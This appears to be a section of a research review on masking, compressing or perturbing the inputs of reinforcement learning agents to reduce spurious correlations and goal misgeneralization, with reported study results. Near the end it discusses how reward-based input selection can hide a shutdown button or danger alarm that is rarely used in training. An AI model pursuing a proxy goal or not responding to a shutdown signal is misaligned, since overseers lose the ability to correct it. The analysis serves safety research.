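In a car-racing game, the agent with the bottleneck scored 914 on ordinary tracks, 866 when the researchers changed the colours, and 900 when they added black bars to the screen. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization on the whole image scored 865, 505 and 615 in the same three conditions. The bottleneck made the agent less sensitive to irrelevant changes in appearance, but didn't ensure that it followed the right road. When the researchers added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. With a cat video in the background, the agent stopped at the cat. Agents trained from scratch against random noise attended only to the noise.

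The agent also looked mostly at the left side of the road, which Tang and colleagues say makes sense because the car always drives anticlockwise around a loop. A bottleneck is unlikely to remove this kind of regularity, since it holds on every training track.

Later versions keep the principle but change the selection step. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) selects candidate objects instead of square patches. *LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026), which concerns image recognition, trains a selector by rewarding it for choosing patches that support accurate answers within a fixed budget.

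An information bottleneck charges for information instead of counting patches. In Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, the method works by compressing the observation s into a noisy summary z, from which the agent chooses its action a. Training minimises

−log q(a | z) + β × KL(p(z | s) ‖ r(z))

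on average. The first term, weighted by how well each action turned out, favours good actions. The second measures how far the summary for this observation differs from a fixed distribution r that doesn't depend on the observation, and β sets the price. The agent acts without the noise, so that the noise doesn't cause needless mistakes.

The method helped agents cross randomly generated rooms to reach a goal. They solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts, while the other agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, agents using the method also scored higher on new levels, but the coin was still at the end of those levels. *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gradually increased the penalty on information during training, and its pole-balancing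 policy coped with physical parameters more than ten times larger than those in training.

A penalty on information can favor a proxy goal over the intended one, because a crude proxy often needs less information. Suppose the box lies to the north in 90% of rooms and is equally likely to lie in each of the other three directions in the rest. A robot that always goes to the box must take in about 0.63 bits per room to choose its direction, while a robot that always goes north needs none. Going to the box earns an extra 0.10 of the full reward per room on average, so going north scores higher once the penalty per bit exceeds about 0.16 of the full reward (0.10 divided by 0.63). In ordinary CoinRun levels, taking in any information about the coin adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data change.

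### Swapping values instead of hiding them

An agent may need two inputs but be misled by the correlation between them. For example, a driving agent may see heavy traffic only by day and light traffic only at night. It needs to see the traffic and may need to know how bright it is outside, but it shouldn't treat one as evidence of the other. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) break such correlations in *Seeing is not Believing* by changing inputs during training.

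Their algorithm picks an input i at random and replaces its value in the current state s with the value from another recorded state, k. It chooses the state that maximises

(sᵢ − kᵢ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sⱼ − kⱼ)²

so that k differs greatly in the chosen input but little in the others. This could turn a busy daytime scene into a busy night-time one. Since no one has observed what happens in the new scene, a learned model predicts the next state and the reward. A penalty encourages the model to use as few inputs as possible for each prediction. The agent then trains on a mixture of real and altered experience.

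The researchers tested agents on eight driving and robot-arm tasks after breaking a correlation that had held in training. On a scale where 1 is an ordinary agent's score with the correlation intact, the method raised the score in the brightness task from 0.56 to 0.99. In a door-opening task, where the positions of the door and its handle had been correlated, the method raised the score from 0.08 to 0.61. With the correlations intact, the new agents scored between 0.92 and 1.06, so they performed little or no worse than ordinary agents.

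A simpler method, which penalised the network for using many inputs, helped when one of the correlated inputs was irrelevant but not when both mattered, as with the door and its handle. Hiding either of those inputs would presumably have hurt, which is the best argument for perturbing inputs instead of removing them.

The swaps can also break real causal links. Altering 20% to 70% of the data worked well, but above 80% the agents did badly whether or not the correlation was present. Ding and colleagues tested the method only on short lists of variables, not images.

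Perturbation also depends on the learned model predicting the right reward in the altered scene. If the coin and the end wall had appeared together in every level, a model could predict the reward equally well from either one. The preference for few inputs would lead it to drop one of them, which could be the coin, since the data would not favor either.

### Testing which inputs the agent controls

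Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, collect new data before training to find which inputs an agent's actions influence. They record 80 runs under a simple control program and 80 with random actions. For each input, they measure the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps and test whether it differs between the two sets of runs. They hide every input that shows no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

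The random actions deal with confounders, such as a hidden cause C that influences both the action and an irrelevant reading:

action ← C → reading

A method that selects inputs by correlation may keep the reading. In one constructed case with 12 irrelevant inputs, a selector that measured correlation by mutual information kept 8.5 of them on average. Choosing actions at random, however, removes C's influence on the action.

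The benefit was large in some tasks. A simulated arm with six useful inputs and 50 distracting ones scored 12 with all of them and 929 after masking, nearly the same as with only the useful inputs (925). Four selectors that used recordings without random actions scored between 5 and 12. A stronger selector, which tried to infer actions from their results, reached 28. Liu and colleagues attribute its low score to the two distractors among its six chosen inputs. But those two replaced useful inputs, so lost information may also explain the score.

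This method keeps the inputs that the agent can influence, which are not always the ones that matter for its goal. In a maze described by fixed coordinates, the mouse's actions don't move the cheese, so the method would hide the cheese. In *Pong*, the agent's shots move the ball and the opponent follows the ball, so the method would probably keep the opponent's paddle. It would also keep the brake light, since braking turns the light on.

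### Why training reward can't expose a perfect proxy

A designer might compare two sets of inputs, one showing the lamp and the other the box. If the lamp stands beside the box in every training room, agents with either set can earn the full reward, so a search that uses only the reward cannot rule out the lamp. If the search breaks the tie by learning speed, it will favour whichever cue is more available, which may well be the lamp.

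More training on levels that don't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal doesn't help because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, those levels give no training signal against pursuing the proxy. A search over sensors, patches or masks has the same problem, since it compares rewards from those levels.

A few separating levels may not be enough if the search uses only the average success rate. If 1% of rooms separate the lamp from the box, an agent that follows the lamp can succeed in 99% of rooms and one that goes to the box in 100%. In the spacecraft study, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate typically extended about five percentage points either way, so a comparison with that much uncertainty would miss the one-point difference. The two agents would score 0% and 100% on the separating rooms alone.

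A designer who doesn't know the proxy can't pick out those rooms by hand, but minimax regret training can find them if it can reach them and the reward there is correct. Training on the levels with the lowest reward isn't a reliable substitute, because some levels offer little reward to any agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this method can still produce goal misgeneralization for that reason.

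The same idea could guide the choice of inputs, although none of these studies tried it. A designer could train an agent on each candidate set of inputs and compare the agents' worst-case regret relative to an agent that sees everything. Hiding the box would count against a set, because the robot would fall short whenever the lamp was away from the box.

A designer can also distinguish the goals by knowing how the reward works. CoinRun's software gives the reward when the character touches the coin, so a designer who reads the code can draw an arrow in the diagram from the coin's position to the utility and none from the end wall. The coin then passes the value-of-information test and the wall does not, even if the two always appear together in training. The test identifies what to keep visible, but an agent may still fail to use it. An expert's answers can add similar information, as in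 the search over input masks for imitation learning. If no level available before deployment separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as agents that ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

### What hiding inputs can cost

An input that a finished policy doesn't need may still help the agent find that policy. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) trained agents to control a physical fluid flow and gave them extra measurements of it. These measurements sped up learning, but the resulting actions could be replayed without any observations under the same stable conditions. The experiment didn't test whether the replayed actions would still work if the flow were disturbed, which is when measurements would matter most.

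Danger signals are easy to discard because they seldom affect the training reward. If an alarm matters in one episode out of 10,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 0.01% of the maximum. A scrambling test would probably mark the alarm as unnecessary, and a bottleneck would penalize the agent for observing it. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. If no one presses the button in training, hiding it doesn't lower the reward, so a search based on reward won't favor keeping it visible. Hiding inputs can also remove the evidence that a proxy has failed, such as a view of the empty spot beside the lamp.

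Hidden variables can also leak through the inputs that remain. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grade. Every optimal predictor may then respond to race, even though race isn't among its inputs. Removing the school as an input prevents this but also discards useful information about the student's education. Race then has value of information too, so the predictor could become more accurate by using any remaining input that revealed it.

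A mask can't separate useful from misleading information within a single input. Liu and colleagues tested inputs that mixed the effects of the agent's actions with unrelated fluctuations. Once the actions accounted for about 5% of an input's variation, their method reliably kept the whole input, including the unrelated 95%.
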